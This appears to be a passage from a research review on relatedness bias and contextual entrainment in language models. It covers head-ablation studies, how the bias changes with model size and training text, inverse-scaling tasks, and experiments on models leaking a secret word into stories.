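Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure from words to sentences. They put "Paris is part of France" before asking which country Tokyo is in, and calculated how much this raised the log probability of the same sentence as the answer, averaged over its tokens. They found the effect in 26 models from seven families.

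For six of these models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they searched for heads separately for each of 16 kinds of fact. They also made a set of shared heads for each model from those that at least eight of the 16 searches had selected, which were 2% to 4% of all heads. With no heads turned off, the models' average accuracy was 77.5% on the plain question and 60.7% when a true but irrelevant sentence came before it.

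| Heads switched off | Sentence entrainment | Change in accuracy, plain question | Change in accuracy, after the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.02 | – | – |
| random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| heads for each kind of fact | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

Switching off the heads for each kind of fact almost eliminated entrainment but lowered accuracy on plain questions the most, and switching off the shared heads was a better compromise. This still reduced performance by 8.7 points in the base version of Gemma 2 9B, a loss that doesn't show in the average, although Liu and Chu say that it doesn't hurt performance. Less repetition also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the same model, the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%, and switching off the shared heads raised it only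 to 9.3%, even though entrainment fell by almost half.

Niu and colleagues had concluded that the heads are specific to each kind of fact, because each search returned a different set. Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, using 19 kinds of relation, including capitals, typical colours, parts of objects and types of animal. In their prompts, a true statement about one thing comes before a question about another, such as a statement of Japan's capital before a question about China's.

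Zheng and Shi subtracted the distracting word's logit from the correct answer's. A distractor can reduce this difference, and their measure, called recovery, is the share of the reduction that switching off heads reverses. If a distractor reduced the difference from 6 to 2 and switching off heads brought it back to 5 (invented numbers), the recovery would be 3/4, or 0.75. They counted only cases in which the correct answer originally had the higher logit and the distractor reduced the difference by at least 0.5, which were about three quarters of their test prompts.

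In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 80 heads found by searching all the relations together gave an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 for 80 heads found by searching only the relation in question. Switching off heads that the single-relation searches seldom selected gave a recovery of 0.08. A recovery above 1 means that the difference ended up larger than it had been without the distractor, as it also did in the experiment with capitals.

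On average, the 80 shared heads included about 33 of the heads found by each narrow search, compared with 6 expected by chance. Narrow searches thus seem to find a common core of heads plus others that matter more for a particular relation. Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one of the 19 narrow searches. This is much weaker evidence, because about 63 would appear if each search selected 80 of the 1,024 heads at random. Zheng and Shi repeated their main experiments on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

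### Related words that have not appeared

None of these head experiments directly tests a word that is related to the context but has not appeared in it, such as "brake" in the parking-ticket sentence. In the studies by Niu and colleagues and by Zheng and Shi, the distracting word is always in the prompt, and the entrainment that Liu and Chu reduced involves a repeated sentence. The results show that a small number of heads contributes to repetition, but not that the same heads produce relatedness bias.

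Liu and Chu also measured how a context affects sentences other than itself, but they did not report how switching off heads changes that effect. A prompt could, for example, place an opinion about immigrants as neighbours before a question about the importance of family. Opinion statements that neither appeared in the prompt nor matched the question still became more probable. Liu and Chu attribute this to shared topic or style, but different sentences can contain many of the same words, so repetition may also have contributed.

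Other evidence separates the two effects better. Pandia and Ettinger found that a distractor naming only Indonesia misled older models about as much as one naming Jakarta. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) reports that words merely close in meaning to a wrong answer, such as "France" when the wrong answer is "French", can lead a model to prefer that answer.

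Jiang and colleagues also studied how a Transformer with a single layer could do this without copying. In their artificial task, each word stands for a list of yes-or-no features, and the context contains mostly words that share features with the answer. Suppose the answer is 1011 and the context contains 1010, 0011 and 1111. None of these is the answer, but the majority value for each feature gives 1011. The Transformer learned to solve the task by using attention to gather the context words and another set of weights to map them to the answer. This shows that even a simple model can learn to predict a word from its associates, though a large model trained on real text may do so differently.

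*When More Becomes Less* (2026) compares repetition with relatedness in larger models. In one condition, part of the prompt contains words close in meaning to a target word instead of repetitions of the target. Only this condition substantially raised the total probability of the target's semantic field (a set of words with related meanings), which reached 16% in Qwen2.5 7B and 11% in OLMo 2 7B. Repetition could explain part of the increase if some words from the field were also in the prompt. The target itself had a probability of 1.3% in Qwen, compared with less than 0.1% when the part of the prompt containing the related words was missing.

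Copying exact words and copying meanings also seem to depend on partly separate heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found some heads that copy individual tokens and others that copy the meanings of whole words, which they call concept induction heads. They replaced the output of selected heads with its average value, which removes the information specific to the text. Without the concept heads, models got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, models could no longer copy nonsense, but mostly kept their performance on the tasks that depend on meaning.

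With 32 of its token heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Llama 3 8B rewrote code in a different form that did the same thing. So a model can use the meaning of earlier words to produce words that have not appeared, even when its ability to copy exact tokens is impaired. The separation between these two abilities was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. Translating a word or replacing it with a synonym is also a narrower task than predicting "brake" in a sentence about a car, because a brake and a car are different things. The token heads in this study are induction heads, which may not be the heads that cause entrainment.

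A more direct test would be to measure how much "car" raises the logit of "brake" when "brake" is not in the prompt, then switch off the entrainment heads and measure again. If the increase disappeared while the model's other predictions stayed intact, the two effects would share a mechanism. If it remained, relatedness bias would depend at least partly on other parts of the model, and methods that suppress repetition would not remove it.

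## Whether the bias grows with scale

If training to predict text produces relatedness bias, a larger model or more training text could strengthen the bias or correct it. People use the word "emergent" in at least three ways, so whether the bias is emergent depends on which meaning is used.

Some researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large models have it, usually after a sudden jump. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) describes emergence as this kind of nonlinearity. Others use the word for anything that grows steadily with scale or that arises without developers training for it.

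Relatedness bias arises without developers training for it, but even small models have it. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, gives words like "medication" a higher probability than words like "guest" in 70% of the pairs from the cure sentences. Sudden jumps in performance can also be misleading. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes tasks in which performance on easy and hard questions follows opposite curves as scale increases. These curves can offset each other, so the overall score stays flat for a while and then seems to jump.

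Whether the bias grows steadily with scale is disputed. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters or the amount of training text, and companies usually increase both together, so comparing two of their models seldom shows which one affected the bias. Researchers can separate the two using the Pythia models, which all learned from the same collection of text, about 300 billion tokens. Their developers saved copies of each model at many points during training.

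### Ten sizes of the same model

In their fourth experiment, Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia on the five-ending sentences. The table shows how often the fully trained models gave the better ending the higher probability. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns, in percentage points.

| Parameters | doctor / medication | patient / medication | guest / stamp | guest / medication | Drop due to relatedness |
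|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 60.6% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 29.7% | 26 |
| 31 million | 71.6% | 61.9% | 63.9% | 38.1% | 26 |
| 70 million | 72.9% | 64.5% | 71.0% | 38.1% | 33 |
| 160 million | 81.9% | 72.3% | 71.6% | 32.9% | 39 |
| 410 million | 87.7% | 70.3% | 74.2% | 28.4% | 46 |
| 1 billion | 90.3% | 72.3% | 78.1% | 33.5% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion | 89.7% | 69.0% | 77.4% | 25.2% | 52 |
| 2.8 billion | 92.9% | 70.3% | 76.8% | 32.3% | 45 |
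| 6.9 billion | 92.9% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 28.4% | 46 |
| 12 billion | 92.3% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 29.0% | 45 |

Larger models did better on most comparisons, but not on the one between "guest" and "medication". The largest model got 45 of the 155 pairs right and the smallest got 46, even though the largest has more than 800 times as many parameters.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't go away as models get larger, and their scores support this up to 12 billion parameters. They don't test statistically whether it gets worse, so the experiment is much weaker evidence of that. The correlation between accuracy on "guest" against "medication" and the logarithm of model size, calculated from their scores, is −0.52. With only ten models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in eight.

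The last column comes closer to measuring the bias itself. Replacing the unrelated impossible word with a related one lowered the smallest model's score by 26 points and the 410-million-parameter model's by 46. In larger models the drop stayed at about 45 points, except at 1.4 billion parameters, where it was 52. By this measure, the bias grew with the number of parameters only among models that are tiny by today's standards.

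The models were also learning which things can discover a cure, so this growth didn't lower the score on "guest" against "medication". Accuracy on "guest" against "stamp" rose from 56% to between 73% and 78%. In the earlier example with two weights, doubling the weights of both fit and relatedness leaves the ranking of the words unchanged, and something similar may have happened here.

But the drop is only a rough measure. A model that can barely tell "guest" from "stamp" often answers almost at random, so related words can't lower its score as much. Part of the increase may therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than a stronger pull towards related words.

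Michaelov and colleagues also point to other families in which smaller models did better on the English pairs. The BLOOM models with 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters outperformed those with 3 and 7 billion, the smallest XGLM model outperformed the larger ones, and the smaller of two mGPT models outperformed the larger.

These differences mostly disappear in Mandarin. The larger mGPT scored 32.8% and the smaller one 29.3%. The best XGLM model had 4.5 billion parameters, and BLOOM 7B did better than every other BLOOM model except the smallest. With only 58 pairs, a difference of two answers changes the score by more than three points, so the Mandarin results don't show the opposite trend either. Michaelov and colleagues also mention that Gemma 1 outperformed Gemma 2, but these are different generations of model, so they differ in more than size.

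### More training text

The saved copies of Pythia show the effect of training on more text while the number of parameters stays the same. Each training step covers about 2 million tokens. The next table averages the scores of all ten model sizes.

| Training steps | Text so far, in tokens | guest / stamp | guest / medication | Drop due to relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 47% | 46% | 1 |
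| 1,000 | 2 billion | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 69% | 37% | 32 |
| 8,000 | 16 billion | 72% | 33% | 39 |
| 64,000 | about 130 billion | 74% | 32% | 42 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 72% | 32% | 40 |

An untrained model has random weights, so its predictions are close to random. The bias grows quickly once training starts, and most of the growth happens in the first 16 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the training text. After that, individual models' scores fluctuate a lot. For example, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on "guest" against "medication" was 29% at step 16,000, 38% at step 32,000 and 28% at the end.

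Michaelov and colleagues write that models trained on more text seem to rely more on relatedness, and that the problem may get worse as developers use more text. This reliance did increase early in training, but the scores hardly changed over the last 280 billion tokens, so they give little reason to expect further growth.

Current models learn from far more text than Pythia did, but the available comparisons are mixed. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, scored 31% on "guest" against "medication", slightly better than Pythia 6.9B. Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on about 8 trillion, scored only 17%. These models differ from Pythia in many other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of more text.

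### Sentences with "few" and "not"

*Rarely a problem?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that larger models do worse. It uses 960 sentences from Urbach and Kutas's (2010) study of human readers, such as "Most squirrels gather nuts" and "Few squirrels gather nuts", along with versions that replace "nuts" with "nails". A model should give "nuts" the higher probability after "most" or "often", and "nails" the higher probability after "few" or "rarely".

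They tested 22 models with up to 175 billion parameters, including the GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT families and early InstructGPT models. OpenAI had trained the InstructGPT models further on human-written and highly rated answers. In every family, larger models did better after "most" and worse after "few". There were small exceptions, such as a slight gain between the OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but no model did better after "few" than a model two or more sizes smaller.

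When Michaelov and Bergen added a full stop after the last word, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did slightly better than the second-largest. They left open whether this was a random fluctuation or the start of a lasting improvement.

Scores after "few" can fall as models grow even if larger models are no worse at processing the word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model ignores the first word of the sentence and prefers "nuts" in 85 of 100 cases. It scores 85% after "most" and 15% after "few". A larger model that also ignores the first word but prefers "nuts" in 95 cases scores 95% and 5%. Its score after "few" is lower only because it has learned more about squirrels.

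The results fit this explanation. Michaelov and Bergen counted how often a model chose correctly after both kinds of quantifier for the same subject, such as squirrels or farmers. In the experiment without full stops, no model did so in more than about 5% of cases, and the share showed no clear trend with model size. They conclude that larger models follow typicality more closely but remain almost insensitive to the quantifier.

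The experiment shows that the link between squirrels and nuts has a growing influence. It does not show whether relatedness or typicality is responsible, because "nuts" is both related to squirrels and typical of what they gather.

Whether "nuts" is a mistake is also debatable. Writers mostly use "few" to deny something that readers might expect, and hardly anyone would write that few squirrels gather nails. Michaelov and Bergen also point out that "few farmers grow crops" could continue sensibly with "in the winter", so they added the full stops. A model judged by how well it predicts text might be right to prefer the related word even when it makes the sentence false.

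People respond in a similar way at first. In the original study, "crops" produced a smaller N400 than "worms" after "few farmers grow", although people who had time to think judged the sentence with "crops" less plausible. Michaelov and Bergen argue that larger models increasingly resemble this early response. If so, larger models might also respond more strongly to related words, because these reduce the N400. The Pythia scores support this prediction only for very small models.

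Negation causes similar errors. Michaelov and Bergen describe a study by Ettinger (2020) in which the larger version of BERT gave "a robin is not a bird" a higher probability than "a robin is not a tree". Human readers also had a smaller N400 to "bird" than to "tree", with or without "not".

### Inverse scaling and its reversals

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as scale increases. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on a public contest to find such tasks, which had 99 submissions and 11 winners. They tested models with up to 280 billion parameters and usually compared them by training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. Compute increases with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

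One winning task, NeQA, adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. For example, a model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon", and "dog" is the related but wrong answer. Small models guess because they can't handle the multiple-choice format. Larger models can handle the format, but they miss the "not" and choose answers like "dog", so their scores fall below 50%.

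McKenzie and colleagues call choosing "dog" a distractor task, an easier task that a model may perform instead of the intended one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that if the training objective makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one, larger and more confident models may choose it more consistently.

This explanation also suggests how the trend could reverse, since a still more capable model might process the "not" correctly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, a pattern the paper calls U-shaped scaling. Performance kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

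Wei and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues both note that the largest PaLM was often no better than the smallest, so a U-shaped curve doesn't mean the largest model has solved the task. The table shows three tasks with different kinds of misleading cues.

| Task | Correct answer | Misleading answer | Trend up to 280 billion parameters | PaLM 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | "pigeon" for "A beagle is not a type of" | "dog" | falls below chance in many families | slight recovery, still below the smallest PaLM | no result |
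| Into the Unknown | a new fact that helps to explain an event | a fact that repeats the description | falls below chance | still falling | does well |
| Memo Trap | "heavy", when told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with it | "fonder" | falls in most families | slight recovery, still below chance | below all GPT-3 models |

None of these tasks isolates the effect of relatedness. In Memo Trap, the misleading answer completes a famous quotation, so a model can fail by reproducing memorized text. The correct answer, "heavy," also appears in the instruction, so contextual entrainment should help the model. The wrong option in Into the Unknown repeats information from the description, so entrainment may instead lead the model to the wrong answer.

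In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen tested the same kind of tasks on Pythia. They used eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training, and estimated separate effects for parameters and text:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 \log_{10} D + \beta_3 (\log_{10} N \times \log_{10} D) + \varepsilon$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A negative β₃ means that more training text lowers accuracy more in larger models. The table gives the t statistic for each effect. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are significant before correction for the number of tests.

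| Task | Parameters | Training text | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| NeQA | 0.79 | −0.08 | 2.45 |
| Into the Unknown | −0.31 | 2.04 | 0.02 |

Performance on Memo Trap fell as models gained parameters and training text, and additional text lowered it more in larger models. Unlike the fourth experiment with the cure sentences, this result comes from a proper statistical test, although the 64 measurements are not independent because they come from only eight training runs. It shows that models increasingly prefer memorized phrases as they scale, which is closer to an n-gram effect than to a preference for related words.

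Performance on NeQA, where the wrong answer is a related word, showed no clear decline. The models may have been too small to show one, since McKenzie and colleagues saw the decline in one Anthropic family only at 13 and 52 billion parameters. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tasks already known to get worse with scale, so the results don't show how common such declines are.

Newer models do much better on many of these tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave nine of them to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini while varying how long the models reasoned. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved with longer reasoning. One exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning. These results are about reasoning length and don't show how size affects models of this generation.

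Inverse scaling hasn't disappeared either. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, with their reasoning modes turned off. Even by its stricter criterion, it found 132 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one. The study searched for such cases, so the number doesn't measure how often they occur.

This history makes it risky to extend the Pythia results to larger models. The flat scores on "guest" against "medication" could be the bottom of a U-shaped curve that rises somewhere beyond 12 billion parameters, or they could stay flat.

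### Leakage in models of different sizes

The effect of relatedness on generated text could also vary with model size. Smilga expected smaller models to show less semantic leakage because they might not have learned the necessary associations. She tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the 109 prompts by Gonen and colleagues and on 720 new prompts about colors. The table gives the Leak-Rates in percent.

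| Prompts | Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 mixed prompts | BERTScore | 69.3 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 74.8 |
| 109 mixed prompts | SentenceBERT | 77.5 | 79.4 | 73.9 | 80.6 |
| 720 color prompts | BERTScore | 60.7 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| 720 color prompts | SentenceBERT | 61.2 | 69.6 | 80.3 | 66.4 |

Smilga concludes that leakage tends to increase with model size, but unevenly. The 3-billion-parameter model had the highest score in three of the four rows, which she attributes mostly to its tendency to repeat the concept from the prompt. Without that model, scores on the color prompts still rise between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but not consistently between 1.5 and 7 billion.

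Smilga reports no significance tests. If each of the 109 prompts counts once, a Leak-Rate of 75% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the differences between the smallest and largest models on those prompts could be due to chance. She also compressed the 7-billion-parameter model to fit it into memory, so it differs from the others in more than size.

Repetition should matter least when the prompt mentions a color and the answer is not a color, as when the prompt describes a man who likes red and the model gives his job as firefighter. On these prompts, the Leak-Rate by BERTScore rose from 65.0% in the smallest model to 88.5% in the largest, while the Leak-Rate by SentenceBERT barely changed, from 70.6% to 70.3%. The apparent effect of size thus depends almost entirely on the similarity measure.

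On another 60 prompts, which contained color-related names and expressions such as "rose-colored glasses", the smallest model leaked more than the largest by both measures. Where small models leaked less, they may have done so because they often did not use the earlier sentence, so more leakage in a larger model can be a side effect of using the context more.

Gonen and colleagues' tests of larger Llama models don't show clearly whether the bias grows with scale. From the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to the 70-billion-parameter one, the Leak-Rate rose when measured with BERTScore but fell slightly when measured with SentenceBERT.

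### Repeated words in larger models

Kukreja and colleagues found clearer trends for contextual entrainment, the increase in a word's probability because it appeared earlier. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and described the results with a power law:

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

*E* is how much the context raises the logit of the distracting word, and *N* is the number of parameters. For related contexts, the exponent *b* was −0.135, so making the model ten times as large multiplied *E* by 0.73. For random contexts, *b* was +0.217, so the same change in size multiplied *E* by 1.65.

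The table compares the smallest and largest models on questions such as "The capital of Germany is". A positive lead means that, after the context, the correct answer has a higher logit than the distracting word, and a negative lead means the reverse.

| Context (distracting word) | Increase in logit, 111M | Increase in logit, 13B | Lead of correct answer, 111M | Lead of correct answer, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
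| Related ("Paris") | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant ("warm") | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random ("Calculator") | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |
| Counterfactual ("Munich") | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |

Larger models were much less likely to give a related but wrong answer. After a related sentence, the smallest model's average logits made a word like "Paris" about 60 times as probable as the correct "Berlin", while the largest model's made "Berlin" about 80 times as probable as "Paris".

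Larger Cerebras-GPT models were trained on proportionally more text, so comparing them can't separate the effects of parameters and text. But Kukreja and colleagues found the same pattern in six Pythia models, all trained on the same text. From 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the increase for related contexts fell from 4.78 to 3.69 logits, while the increase for random contexts rose from 1.68 to 2.78. More parameters are therefore enough to produce both trends.

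"Paris" is already in the context here, so it is repeated as well as related. The falling numbers for related contexts therefore don't necessarily contradict the idea that relatedness bias grows. The smaller increase for "Paris" could mean that relatedness has less influence in larger models, or that larger models better recognize that a sentence about the Eiffel Tower doesn't answer a question about Germany.

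Kukreja and colleagues favor the second kind of explanation. They suggest that both copying and the ability to filter out misleading statements grow with model size, but that a word like "Calculator" contains no statement to filter out. They didn't look inside the models to test this. A test of relatedness alone would need a context such as "The tourists climbed the Eiffel Tower", which suggests Paris without naming it.

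### Less reliance on short word sequences

Relatedness bias might shrink with scale if larger models depend less on which words occur together. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, report that larger Pythia models are less sensitive to co-occurrence statistics. They compared the models' predictions with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. The correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

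But a model that relies less on such short sequences must use something else to predict the next word, which could be relatedness to the wider context, knowledge of events, or both.

One of the sentences begins "He hated bees and feared encountering a". In a model with 160 million parameters, the five most probable continuations included "swarm", "bee" and "new". In a model with 2.8 billion, "new" had dropped out of the top five, which now included "colony" and what were probably the first parts of "wasp" and "hive". These words are all related to bees and most of them fit the sentence, so a stronger preference for related words can improve predictions.

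The larger models' predictions also followed the human answers more closely overall. But when Jacobs and Grobol compared which words were close in meaning in the two sets of answers, the overlap rose only from 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model to 49.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. With narrower definitions of closeness, size made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that larger models choose words with more human-like meanings, and the study didn't test related words that don't fit their context.

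### More reliance does not always mean more errors

A model can rely more on relatedness and still make fewer errors if its knowledge of what fits improves faster. In the Pythia models, wrong answers on "doctor" versus "medication" fell from 39% in the smallest model to 8% in the largest, and wrong answers on "patient" versus "medication" fell from 44% to 26%. The larger models did better except when the possible word was both unusual and unrelated to the context.

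After "few", errors increased although the models' sensitivity to the quantifier showed no clear change, because the models had learned more about what usually happens. An error rate alone therefore can't show how strongly a model relies on relatedness. In the experiment with repeated words, the largest model raised the logit of "Calculator" more than twice as much as the smallest did, but the correct answer also had a larger lead over "Calculator" in the largest model, so a change in logits can't show how often a model will be wrong.

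The best evidence that the bias grows with parameter count, when relatedness is separated from repetition and typicality, comes from Pythia models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The Pythia models from 2.8 to 12 billion show no further increase. The trend after "few" extends to GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, at least without the added full stop, but in that test relatedness and typicality favor the same word. Michaelov and colleagues' tests of "guest" against "medication" stop at 14 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the bias is stronger or weaker in the much larger models that companies now offer.

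## What instructions and reasoning change

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that only continue a text. The bias could be weaker in chatbots, because users can tell them to ignore something and many of them reason before they answer. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't remove leakage by itself, since the instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. Explicitly telling a model to keep a concept out of its answer is a more direct test of whether instructions help.

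### Stories with a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West put a secret word such as "violin" in a model's prompt, told the model not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader model then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one whose secret was "violin", so guessing would be right half the time. By default, the same model wrote and read the stories.

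None of the stories contained the secret word, but they were often about the thing it named. When the secret word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument and its bow. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a large lens.

A high Leak-Rate may partly reflect coherent writing, but here the prompt forbids any influence, so a story about a violin is a mistake.

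Holtzman and West used 15 secret words. They compared each story with the 14 others, asked about both words for each pair, and showed the stories in both orders, which gives 420 comparisons per model. In a separate test, the reader had up to 20 tries to name the exact word.

| Model | Right story picked, "do not hint at it" | Right story picked, "avoid any associations" | Exact word named, "do not hint at it" |
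|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

The instruction not to hint helped in most of the models that Holtzman and West also tested without it. When the prompt said only "Your word is 'violin'", which a model could reasonably take as a topic, readers picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. The instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 points for the first three and by 57 points for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction.

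### Do all seven models leak?

Holtzman and West write that all seven models leak the secret. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they base this on scores below 50%, arguing that a reader who is wrong more than half the time must be picking up a trace of the secret and misreading it. By their significance test, a score as far from 50% as GPT-5.4's would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the test assumes that the 420 comparisons are independent, and they come from only 15 stories.

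Suppose the stories contained no trace of the secrets, and the reader always picked the story that suited the word better. The score for "copper" would then depend on where the "copper" story ranked among the 15 by how well it suited the word, and could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average over 15 words would fall between about 34% and 66% in 95% of cases. GPT-5.4's scores for single words also vary from 0% for "bracket" and 4% for "copper" to 100% for "entropy".

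By this stricter standard, Llama 4, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet still leak, but the scores of Grok 4, Gemini and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Other models could not reliably pick the right GPT-5.4 story either. Opus did so 43.3% of the time and DeepSeek 50.0%. But Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did.

Holtzman and West repeated the experiment with 15 fairly common nouns drawn at random and with 15 words that each model chose for itself. The four models that clearly leaked scored between 60% and 78% on these sets, while GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% and 32.6%. Its average over all three sets is 38.5%, slightly below the 41% to 59% range expected by chance with 45 words. GPT-5.4 may therefore steer its stories a little away from the secret. That would still be an influence, but "leak" is a misleading word for it, because a reader could use it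 only by knowing in advance to reverse the answer.

### Avoidance, decoys and jokes

Under a stronger instruction to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret, every model except DeepSeek scored well below 50%, even by the stricter standard. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety.

Holtzman and West conclude that models can't be neutral about a secret and write either towards it or away from it. But a model that follows this instruction should get a low score, because a story that avoids everything to do with violins should contain less about violins than one that avoids everything to do with copper.

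The reversal does reveal information, but that information is hard to use. When Holtzman and West told readers to look for topics that a story conspicuously avoided, Grok picked the right story 69.8% of the time and Opus 59.5%, while the other four models with results stayed below 50%. Across all seven models, the reader named the exact word in only 2 of 210 attempts, compared with 45 of 210 under the weaker instruction.

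A departure from a model's habits can also reveal the secret word. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet usually set its stories in a lighthouse regardless of the secret word (10 or 11 of 15), but it set the story whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

In another experiment, the prompt told the model to focus on a different word, the decoy, and to mention neither word. For Llama 4, readers then picked the right story only 51% of the time for the real secret, but 71% of the time for the decoy. For Opus and DeepSeek, the score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points. The decoy did not redirect Sonnet's stories in this way. A decoy can therefore help hide a secret, but it does so by giving the model another irrelevant concept to write about.

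The reader also tried to name the word behind each of 75 stories. It found the real secret in 12 and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same story. Holtzman and West take this as evidence that a model writes towards one concept at a time. However, if finding one word were independent of finding the other, about one in five such sets of 75 stories would still show no overlap.

Short jokes showed no leakage, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and the same library joke for the other four, so its jokes revealed almost nothing about the secret. Long jokes of three or four paragraphs leaked in some models, with scores of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories, but only Llama 4's essays clearly leaked. Leakage therefore seems to depend not just on length but also on how many choices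 the task leaves open, such as the setting and the characters.

A theme in the prompt can sometimes influence a model more than a command does. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Prompts about being first, which didn't tell the model what to choose, made models pick option A more often than the command "Always pick the first answer" did. The researchers searched through many prompts for the most effective ones, so the result doesn't show that ordinary themes have such a strong effect.

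### Leakage and the skill of the reader

Holtzman and West also report that leakage rises sharply with model size. They found none in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion.

These scores depend on how well a model detects leaks as well as on how much it leaks. By default, the same model writes the stories and judges them. The checks with outside readers cover only Llama 4, Opus, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, so the smaller models apparently judged their own stories. A small model could write a story full of violins and then fail to pick it out. If it always answered "Story 1", it would score exactly 50% however much its stories leaked, because each pair appears in both orders.

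The choice of reader mattered even among large models. Opus picked the right Llama 4 story 77% of the time, and DeepSeek 64%. Smilga also found leakage in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using Leak-Rate tests, which need no reader model. Those models weren't told to hide anything, but the result makes it less likely that small models don't leak. Having Opus read the stories from every size of Llama and Gemma would show whether the writing changes with size.

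### Reasoning with related distractors

Reasoning can help a model identify related material as irrelevant, but it also gives the model more opportunities to return to that material. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tested this with very easy questions. One prompt, for example, contains the sentence "You have a cat and a dog", one to five irrelevant statements about the animals' probable weights, and a question about how many animals there are, to which the answer is always two.

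In one experiment, the researchers set the length of the reasoning through the prompt. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another, they let the models decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest.

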